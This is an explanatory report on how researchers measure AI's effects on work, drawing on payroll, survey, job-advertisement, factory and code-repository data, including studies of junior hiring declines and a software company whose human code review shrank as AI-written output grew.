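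People give Claude Code more autonomy than they give chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's June edition compared them across 31 kinds of output and found that autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26, and by 0.37 points overall on the five-point scale. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both sides used Claude Sonnet, so the choice of model doesn't explain all of the difference.

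OpenAI calls this kind of work "delegated". Its study of Codex treats the delegated workflow, in which the system performs actions for the user, as the right unit of analysis, according to Virtualization Review (2026). Users can delegate work in this sense and still supervise it closely. For example, an agent may score high on autonomy because it chooses the layout, text and code of the wholesaler's new website, while the owner still decides whether to publish it.

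By contrast, Claude would probably give the invoice system a low autonomy score, because comparing an invoice with an order involves few choices. If the owner then let the software pay small invoices without a clerk's approval, the provider's records would look the same as before, provided the software sent the model the same documents and got the same answer back. This is because the clerk gave that approval in the accounting software.

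## Employment, earnings and production records

If the wholesaler's purchasing clerk leaves and the owner doesn't replace her, the next payroll lists one fewer employee. Wages and taxes depend on payroll records, so employers have good reason to keep them accurate, and the records measure pay and headcount almost without error. Hours are nearly as reliable, but a clerk on a fixed salary who finishes early because she used a chatbot is still recorded as working her usual hours.

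Payroll and tax forms don't record AI use, so researchers either survey workers and link their answers to the records or infer AI use from workers' occupations. The surveys identify AI users only among those who answered. Occupation data are available for millions of workers, but they only indicate where AI could be useful.

### Danish chatbot users and their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey to the records of Denmark's national statistics office. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. The office invited 115,000 workers through the official digital mailbox that every Dane has, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time, and the 2024 answers cover 7,000 workplaces. To check whether the low response rate distorted the results,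 they randomly varied the reward for taking part. The findings didn't depend on how willing people were to answer.

In the records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers with neither a chatbot nor encouragement. It would be easy to credit the chatbots, but these users had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

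effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

If users earned 109 before ChatGPT and non-users 100, and both groups then got 5% raises, users would still earn 9% more, but the estimated effect on earnings would be zero. The Danish results look much like this. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users, early adopters or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. They found no significant effect in any single occupation either, though those estimates are much less precise.

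The workers themselves agreed, with 97.7% of users saying that chatbots had not affected their pay. The average pay gain users reported was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on occupation and employer, or roughly a tenth of the percentage of time they said they had saved. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other work tasks, and fewer than 10% spent it on breaks or leisure.

A bound of 2% doesn't rule out modest benefits. If chatbots saved 3% of working time and half of that gain went into higher pay, earnings would rise by 1.5%, which the study couldn't distinguish from zero. The results also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common in offices.

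Chatbot users changed occupation more often. Between ChatGPT's release and December 2024, the time they worked in their newest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, so the chatbot may have had little to do with the raise.

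### What employers' encouragement changed

About 43% of Danish employers in these occupations encouraged staff to use chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had still tried one at work and 7% used one every day. Where employers encouraged use but did nothing else, 76% had tried one and 18% used one daily. Where they provided a company chatbot without encouragement or training, 57% had tried one. In workplaces with all three measures, 93% had tried one, 28% used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

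These comparisons don't prove that encouragement caused the higher use, since managers may encourage chatbots where staff already like them. But firms' age, size, productivity and other measured characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, and adjusting for the tasks people do doesn't change the pattern. It therefore seems likely that managers can deepen staff's use of chatbots considerably simply by encouraging it.

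Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of users where the employer did nothing and about 17% where the employer was active. Of the new tasks involving AI, 35% were checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of this work was defensive, such as teachers looking for homework written by AI. Still, it shows that early adoption can add human oversight as well as remove it.

### Young workers in American payrolls

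The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The records contain ages and job titles but nothing about AI, so the researchers sorted occupations into five groups using scores of their exposure to large language models.

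Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it rose by about 10%. If 100 young people worked in each kind of job at the start, 89 and 110 did at the end:

89 / 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Only about half of the gap is jobs that disappeared, and the rest is growth that exposed occupations missed.

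Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Most British executives who plan job cuts also expect to make them by hiring less rather than dismissing staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's labels to separate occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude (automation) from those where they work with it (augmentation). Young workers' employment fell where automation was common. Their employment growth was 8 to 10 points lower where the automation share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. Augmentation made no significant difference for young workers. The labels are imprecise, but the result holds in the first and later editions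 of Anthropic's data.

Base pay hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) even found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if a firm stops hiring juniors and its better-paid senior staff stay.

### Interest rates, the pandemic boom and education

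The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could have caused the drop in hiring. Remote work and education could also explain it, because exposed jobs are more often office jobs for graduates. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

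| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. The timing is a better argument against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

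Education is the most serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves an estimate compatible with no gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may be best at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But graduates may also have had trouble for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The data can't separate these explanations, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, among occupations that employ few graduates, the exposed ones also did worse, which favors AI as an explanation.

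Another objection is that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had brought it back to its starting level by November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere correction would have stopped there. That is reasonable, but the speed of the decline is awkward for an explanation based on AI:

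mid-2020 to November 2022: 13 / 2.4 ≈ 5.4 points per year

November 2022 to June 2026: 17 / 3.6 ≈ 4.7 points per year

The decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. AI may have become the cause just as the correction ended, but the cause may instead be something else that had been hurting these jobs since 2020. A slump in the technology industry is an unlikely explanation, since excluding technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the results.

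With five alternative exposure scores, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13%. However, none of the scores measures whether a particular employer uses AI, and Bick and colleagues found that such scores can predict actual use poorly.

The result also may not fully apply outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger than other firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the household survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the survey weights its answers may explain some of this.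 The decline therefore looks real in white-collar services, but 19% is probably too high for the whole country.

### A Danish test of the American result

Denmark's records allow a more direct test because they show which employers promoted chatbots. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. At most, encouragement could have lowered the share of early-career workers at a workplace by a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, the largest possible contribution to the overall decline was

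0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

The share fell by about 0.6 points in all, so encouragement explains less than a quarter of it.

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms need fewer junior staff once they give their employees chatbots. But AI can also eliminate jobs at firms that don't use it, for instance when a translation agency loses customers to chatbots. Other firms may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay. But the survey included only people with jobs, so it missed those whom nobody hired, who are the most likely to have noticed an effect. The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data, which show the gap still growing.

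### An estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research organization, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

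The 700,000 is a measured decline, but the other 800,000 or so are jobs that would exist only if the old trend had continued. Small changes to the trend matter a great deal over seven years:

(33.4 / 31.9)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 0.7% per year

The estimate of missing jobs falls to zero if factors unrelated to AI slowed white-collar employment growth by 0.7 percentage points per year after 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. The estimate is therefore useful for measuring how weak white-collar employment has been, but it provides very little evidence of how much of the weakness is due to AI.

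Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They warn that young people could lose the routine work that gives them experience. That would eventually leave firms with fewer people who can check what AI does.

### Factories that did worse before they did better

The Census Bureau's manufacturing data record what firms produce, which payrolls don't. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines production records with two surveys of AI use, covering 2017 and 2021. In the second, which was mandatory, plant managers answered questions about AI in six functions, such as quality control and maintenance, and about particular technologies, such as machine vision. Of the roughly 28,500 plants it covered, 22.8% used AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang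 and colleagues, 2026).

In the 2021 data, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 1.3% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor, equipment and materials used. A second method tries to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants by comparing them according to whether a lack of AI skills had held them back. It gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having those skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It is also valid only if such skills affect productivity solely through AI, which is hard to check.

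Over a longer period, the relationship was positive. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity by 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% over the four years.

Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance first dips and then rises above its starting point. Suppose a factory that makes pipe fittings installs cameras that detect faulty parts. At first the system rejects good parts, so the manager keeps the human inspectors and stores extra half-finished fittings in case the line stops. This raises costs without raising output. Once the staff have adjusted the system and reorganized the line around it, the factory can produce more than before with the same inputs.

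The data show signs of this process. Plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, invested more in robots and cut staff in the short run. Older plants lost the most, and many dropped management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to dropping these routines. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, from April 2025, put the share at about a third, so the exact figure is uncertain.

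A J-curve can make a technology look like a failure just when it is spreading fastest, because many adopters are then in the dip. Suppose each adopter loses 4% of its productivity for two years and afterward produces 6% more than before. If 10% of firms adopted more than two years ago and 20% did so recently, the average effect across all firms is

0.10 × 6 − 0.20 × 4 = −0.2%

Two years later, if nobody else adopts, it is

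0.30 × 6 = +1.8%

The invented figures also show that a negative average early on can't distinguish a useful technology from a useless one, because both bring losses in the first years.

The evidence for the later gains is weaker than the evidence for the dip. McElheran and colleagues don't know when each plant adopted AI, so they couldn't track the same plants through the dip and recovery. The gains also apply only to firms that survived, which excludes any that failed partly because of AI. The study covers AI for prediction and machine vision from before ChatGPT. A chatbot for writing emails requires much less reorganization than those systems and should cause a smaller dip, but a system that approves invoices would probably require more, as machine vision does in a factory.

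### Why the measured effects are small

Danish earnings, American base pay and total employment in exposed occupations have barely moved, and nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs. Firms may be using AI too lightly for it to matter, or they may still be reorganizing around it. AI may also have larger effects that the records miss.

Light use by individual workers doesn't fully explain the Danish results, because heavy users didn't stand out even when they saved more than an hour a day. Light use by firms remains a plausible explanation, since someone who uses a chatbot every day may still work at a firm that has changed nothing else. In the Census Bureau's survey, job cuts were associated with a higher number of business functions using AI, which the Danish study didn't measure.

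Slow adjustment would produce effects that grow with the time since adoption. The factory results fit this pattern well, and the widening gap for young Americans also fits if AI is causing it. Danish early adopters saw no change in pay after their first year or two, but that may have been too soon to see one, since the two manufacturing surveys were four years apart.

Poor measurement almost certainly hides something. ADP's pay data leave out bonuses and commissions, and Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' financial results only up to 2022, so they couldn't test whether chatbots raised output. Errors in recording who uses AI also shrink the estimates. If a fifth of supposed users don't use it and a fifth of supposed non-users do, a true effect of 3% appears as

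0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8%

Errors of this kind are probably much larger when researchers infer AI use from occupation than when they ask workers.

To separate the three explanations, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted AI, how heavily it uses it, and what it then produced and paid, including firms that later closed. If, among firms that adopted at the same time, heavier users showed larger effects, light use would be the main reason the average effects are small. If effects grew over the years at firms whose use stayed the same, the reason would be slow adjustment. If output rose while pay and headcount stayed flat, researchers would have been measuring the wrong outcomes. AI providers' logs and payment records show when firms used AI and how much, but ADP's data don't identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match the two. Even with matched records, researchers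 couldn't be sure that AI caused the differences, because firms choose when to adopt it. A company that introduced AI at randomly chosen branches first would provide better evidence.

The answer also affects how much warning people will get. If firms still use AI only lightly, larger effects depend on purchases and decisions they have yet to make, but if adjustment is slow, some of those effects will come from AI that firms have already installed.

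## Job advertisements

Job advertisements can help date a firm's adoption of AI. A company that advertises for an engineer to build a language model into its customer service is probably about to use one, and the advertisement gives the firm's name, a date and a description of the work. Data companies have collected online advertisements for years, so researchers can find when each firm first asked for AI skills. They can't recover that from a survey unless somebody asked the question at the time.

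### Counting AI specialists

The first studies to track AI through job advertisements looked for specialists, such as data scientists who could train a machine-learning model. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) summarizes two of them. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo (2022) used US advertisements from 2010 to 2018 to find workplaces whose tasks and skills suited AI. These workplaces hired less, but the effect was too small to detect across occupations or industries. Babina and colleagues (2024) combined advertisements with résumés to measure firms' investment in AI in the 2010s, and found that the investing firms grew faster in sales, employment and innovation.

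Counting job advertisements for specialists was a reasonable way to measure AI adoption while firms needed specialists to use AI. Chatbots removed that need, because office staff could use them without help from their employer. The share of US advertisements mentioning AI peaked in early 2022, fell as firms hired fewer machine-learning specialists, and began to recover only in mid-2023, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The share therefore showed no growth in the first months after ChatGPT's release, even though office workers were starting to try it.

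### Builders and users

An employer may mention AI in a job advertisement because the new employee will build AI systems or because they will use them. For example, the plumbing-parts wholesaler might advertise for a developer to connect a language model to its accounting software, or for a purchasing clerk with experience of chatbots. An advertisement for a developer is better evidence that the firm is changing how it works. But a wholesaler that buys a ready-made AI invoice system may hand over the same decisions to AI without advertising for a developer.

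Some researchers count any mention of generative AI in an advertisement, whether as a required skill or as part of the work. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) does this and finds that the industries with the most mentions are also the ones whose executives talk about it most to investors. *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) compares advertisements from 2024 with adoption rates from Bick and colleagues' survey of workers. Across groups of occupations the correlation was 0.72, so advertisements accounted for about half of the variation in adoption (0.72² ≈ 0.52). They also seemed to understate how many workers used generative AI. Advertisements are therefore a reasonable way to compare use across occupations but a poor way to estimate how many people use generative AI.

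### Junior jobs at firms that hire AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger count only builders, whom they call integrators. Their study, last revised in May 2026, combines nearly 200 million advertisements posted since September 2021 with the LinkedIn résumés of about 66 million workers. The résumés show who worked at each of 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025.

To find adopters, they first searched for advertisements containing terms such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", and found 603,152. They then used a language model to identify those for jobs that involved building or operating generative AI systems in the firm's own work, which left 131,845, or about one in five. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one of these. The 10,433 adopters are 3.7% of the firms but have 16% of the positions.

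The main analysis compares adopters with other firms using difference-in-differences. Junior employment followed the same path in both groups until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

A second comparison sets juniors against seniors within each firm:

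effect = (junior change − senior change at adopters) − (junior change − senior change at other firms)

This removes anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as the loss of a big customer. Hosseini and Lichtinger also adjusted for trends that affected juniors and seniors differently in each industry, and the result was again about 9%. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed. Senior employment in those occupations showed no such fall.

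Fewer hires, not more departures, account for the decline. Adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than the comparison predicts, while 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% fall in hiring, but they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger. They made about 30 hires a quarter, and about half were juniors, so the fall at adopters was closer to

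4.0 / (29.9 × 0.496) ≈ 27%

The text of the advertisements hints at the cause. In a sample of 1,000 firms, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched each advertisement to O\*NET tasks and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior advertisements relative to those of other firms, but not in senior ones. They found no sign that juniors with AI were taking over work that seniors used to do. The decline in junior tasks is only marginally significant, so it supports the idea that AI replaced junior work but does not establish it.

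Even at face value, the effect on the whole job market was small by early 2025. Juniors made up roughly 41% of staff at adopters and 55% elsewhere, so adopters employed about

(0.16 × 0.41) / (0.16 × 0.41 + 0.84 × 0.55) ≈ 12%

of all juniors in the sample. A 9% loss among them is about 1% of junior jobs, assuming that other firms didn't change their own hiring in response.

### How unusual the adopters are

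Adopters averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms. About a quarter of adopters were in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and 47% of their juniors worked in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22% elsewhere. The definition of an adopter explains part of the difference in size. If every advertisement had a 0.066% chance of being for an integrator, a firm that posted 100 advertisements would have a 6% chance of counting as an adopter, and one that posted 5,000 would have a 96% chance. Adopters are therefore more likely to be heavy recruiters, which may have had more hiring to cut after the boom of 2021 and 2022.

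Hosseini and Lichtinger tested one such explanation, that adopters are more sensitive to interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, surprise changes in monetary policy didn't affect junior employment differently at adopters than at other firms. This is some evidence against the explanation, but interest rates never rose as steeply in that period as they did from 2022.

Many firms that adopt generative AI never advertise for people to integrate it. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added firms whose employees described doing this work on their LinkedIn profiles, the number of adopters rose from 10,433 to 38,441. Nearly three-quarters of the 38,441 had posted no integrator advertisement, and even this count is too low, because only 42% of positions have any description. The decline in junior employment was about the same size under the wider definition, which makes the result less likely to depend on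 the kind of firm that advertises. The wider definition still leaves out firms whose staff only use chatbots.

This may explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no comparable effect in Denmark. They studied workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which are adopters in the user sense. Perhaps junior hiring falls when firms build AI into their operations but hardly changes when they give their staff a chatbot. That would fit the Census Bureau's findings on job cuts. This is a guess, because the two countries' labor markets differ in many other ways, but a survey could test it by asking firms about both kinds of adoption.

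*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses direct records of adoption, found a similar pattern in one occupation. Firms that bought an AI coding assistant hired fewer early-career workers from outside and dismissed no more people than before. These firms had also been growing faster than others before the assistant existed, so simple comparisons between adopters and other firms can mislead.

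### The decline began too early

Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advertisement, so by the end of 2022 about 480 of the 10,433 adopters (5%) had posted one. But junior employment across the whole group started to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Most of these firms apparently cut junior hiring before they looked for anyone to install AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers expected AI to do junior work soon and chose to hire less rather than dismiss people later. This is plausible, and mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. But it is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, junior employment did not decline significantly in the two years before that date, started falling about two quarters after it, and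 was 8% lower after two years. If firms that first advertised in late 2024 had been cutting back since early 2023, the decline should have been visible before the advertisement. Either the dates are imprecise or something besides AI contributed to the fall in 2023.

Studies of advertisements by occupation point to an earlier start. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that junior advertisements in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones after ChatGPT's release. However, the gap had opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and its trend didn't change at the release. The gap also disappeared once they accounted for which jobs people could do remotely. According to the summary in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that junior and senior advertisements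 in highly exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since the spring of 2022.

Neither result refutes Hosseini and Lichtinger, who compared firms within industries rather than occupations across the economy. Total advertisements at firms that adopted AI also began to fall relative to other firms only in early 2023, which supports their dating, although those data don't separate junior from senior jobs. But the occupational studies weaken the broader claim that AI explains the shortage of entry-level jobs. An analysis that starts in January 2023 can't distinguish a new decline from one already under way, and the payroll evidence on young workers has the same problem.

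### How often advertisements mention AI in 2026

In the United States, the share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI rose from 4.2% at the end of 2025 to nearly 5% at the end of February, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job seeker searches for AI roles have grown* (2026). The lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026) reports a share of 5.4% for April.

The data company Lightcast gives a lower figure. Its *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that 2.5% of US advertisements mention AI skills, 55% more than a year earlier. Lightcast counts an advertisement only if it lists at least one skill from a catalog of AI skills, while Indeed counts any mention of AI or a related term. Lightcast also updates its catalog every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), so some of the growth may come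 from skills added to the catalog.

The most recent figures are from Australia, where advertisements mentioning AI skills on the job site SEEK rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026 while all advertisements fell 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The share mentioning AI skills therefore grew by about 84% (1.726 / 0.936 ≈ 1.84). Part of that growth comes from the fall in total advertisements, which can raise the share even if no employer asks for AI skills more often.

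By 2024, 51% of the advertisements asking for AI skills were for jobs outside computing, according to Lightcast. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) reports that mentions of AI have since increased in every occupational group, including sales, accounting, banking and marketing, though they remain most common in white-collar work. An Indeed analysis reported by HR Dive found that advertisements for technology, management and creative jobs mention AI because the work involves using or developing it, while those in health care and services mostly mention it because the employer uses it for hiring.

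About a quarter of the advertisements Indeed studied mentioned AI but gave hardly any indication of how the job would involve it. Axios calls these mentions performative and gives the example of a company describing itself as "AI-first". An Indeed economist told Axios that many employers are interested in AI but do not know what they want to do with it. As AI becomes fashionable, such phrases can spread faster than the technology. They may later disappear because employers take AI skills for granted, just as few employers now ask whether office staff can use email.

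Small firms hardly appear in these data. In late 2025, only about one company in 20 had an advertisement on Indeed that mentioned AI, and 1% of companies posted almost 90% of those advertisements, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI at the time, so most adopters probably had no advertisement that mentioned it. The wholesaler might advertise two or three jobs a year and would have few chances to mention AI even if it used AI everywhere. According to HRD's *Indeed report shows uneven AI uptake across employers*, 8.5% of Australian employers had posted an AI-related advertisement by February 2026, and government agencies, a group the Census Bureau's survey leaves out, were up to 16 months behind private employers.

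An advertised job may also stay empty, or the employer may never have meant to fill it. Ontario now requires employers with 25 or more staff to disclose whether an advertised vacancy exists (Poysa, *Reminder for Ontario employers incoming public job posting requirements*). Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters seem to have followed through on average, since mentions of AI in their employees' job descriptions rose by about 3.5 percentage points after 2021, against 0.7 points at other firms. Still, their data count a firm with one unfilled vacancy as an adopter, the same as a firm with a department of fifty integrators, so the measure captures an intention to use AI and almost nothing about how extensively the firm uses it.

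### What happened when Ontario required disclosure

From January 2026, the same Ontario rules required employers to state whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the share of Ontario advertisements mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. *Ontario* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the share rose from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada, partly because large employers used the same text everywhere. The average for a group of advanced economies including the United States was 7%.

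Ontario's employers can't have tripled their use of AI in seven months, so the jump shows how easily wording can change without any change in adoption. A researcher who didn't know about the law would badly misread it. The jump also suggests that many employers had been using AI in hiring without mentioning it. If the disclosures were true, AI played some part in hiring for at least 19% of the jobs advertised there (28 − 9). But some cautious employers may have added the sentence just to avoid a fine.

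Many of these advertisements also state that a person makes the final hiring decision. These statements are among the few public records about delegation, and a regulator could check them by comparing the software's recommendations with the people the firm hired.

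## Software development and AI laboratories

Software developers use AI far more than most other workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of developers in a 2026 survey used it daily. Among all US workers, 12% did in late 2025. Developers also leave unusually complete records, because the systems that store their code log who wrote each change, who checked it and when it went into the product. These logs show whether a person approved the work, which surveys, payments and payrolls mostly miss.

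Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code in over 30 million changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of functions (short, reusable blocks of code) in the programming language Python in the United States. Some companies have since reached much higher shares. He and colleagues studied one where AI wrote about 90% of code changes by April 2026, according to the company's own labels.

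### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells software to other businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which another developer normally reviews before it is merged, or added to the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

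He et al. obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing when each developer used AI. Their main analysis covers the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 started using AI and 113 apparently never did. They used difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use stayed the same.

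The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. AI probably caused only part of this rise, and the size of its effect is much less certain than its direction. In the estimate that He and colleagues prefer, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the increase grew with use to 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't started yet, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

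Engineers who have to produce more pull requests can split their work into smaller ones. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in the number of pull requests. But longer pull requests may just contain wordier code, and nobody measured how useful the added work was.

Junior and senior engineers gained about equally. Output rose by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Many established firms depend on old software, so they may gain less than the company studied. The researchers treat their result as an upper bound.

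### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

Human reviews also became less detailed. He et al. distinguish reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. The table combines the shares they report with the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. All numbers in the table are approximate.

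| Human review | Share before (%) | Share in April 2026 (%) | Number before | Number in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 21 | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 47 | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 32 | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the share they commented on fell by almost half. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Reviewers apparently did as much detailed work as before and approved the additional code without comment, left it to AI, or did both. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

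A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. The records show how long changes waited, but not how long anyone spent reading them. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company reduced its overall waiting times by sending fewer changes through detailed human review, not by reviewing them faster.

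The company has seen no obvious sign of worse code so far. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is decent evidence that quality has not suddenly collapsed, but weak evidence that less review is harmless. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and less review could delay that. Neither measure captures code that works today but is hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches developers how their colleagues' code works, so a company that reviews less may have fewer people who understand its product.

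The change resembles the one at the plumbing-parts wholesaler, where the clerk first checked every invoice, then only approved payments, and finally saw just a sample. The software company set its target in merged pull requests, so its managers could have met it without noticing that people were checking a smaller share of the code.

### Much more code, slightly more software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's records to see when each started using AI tools. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

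They distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on an assigned task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of code changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The table shows how much the combined effect of all three shrinks at later stages.

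| Stage of production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
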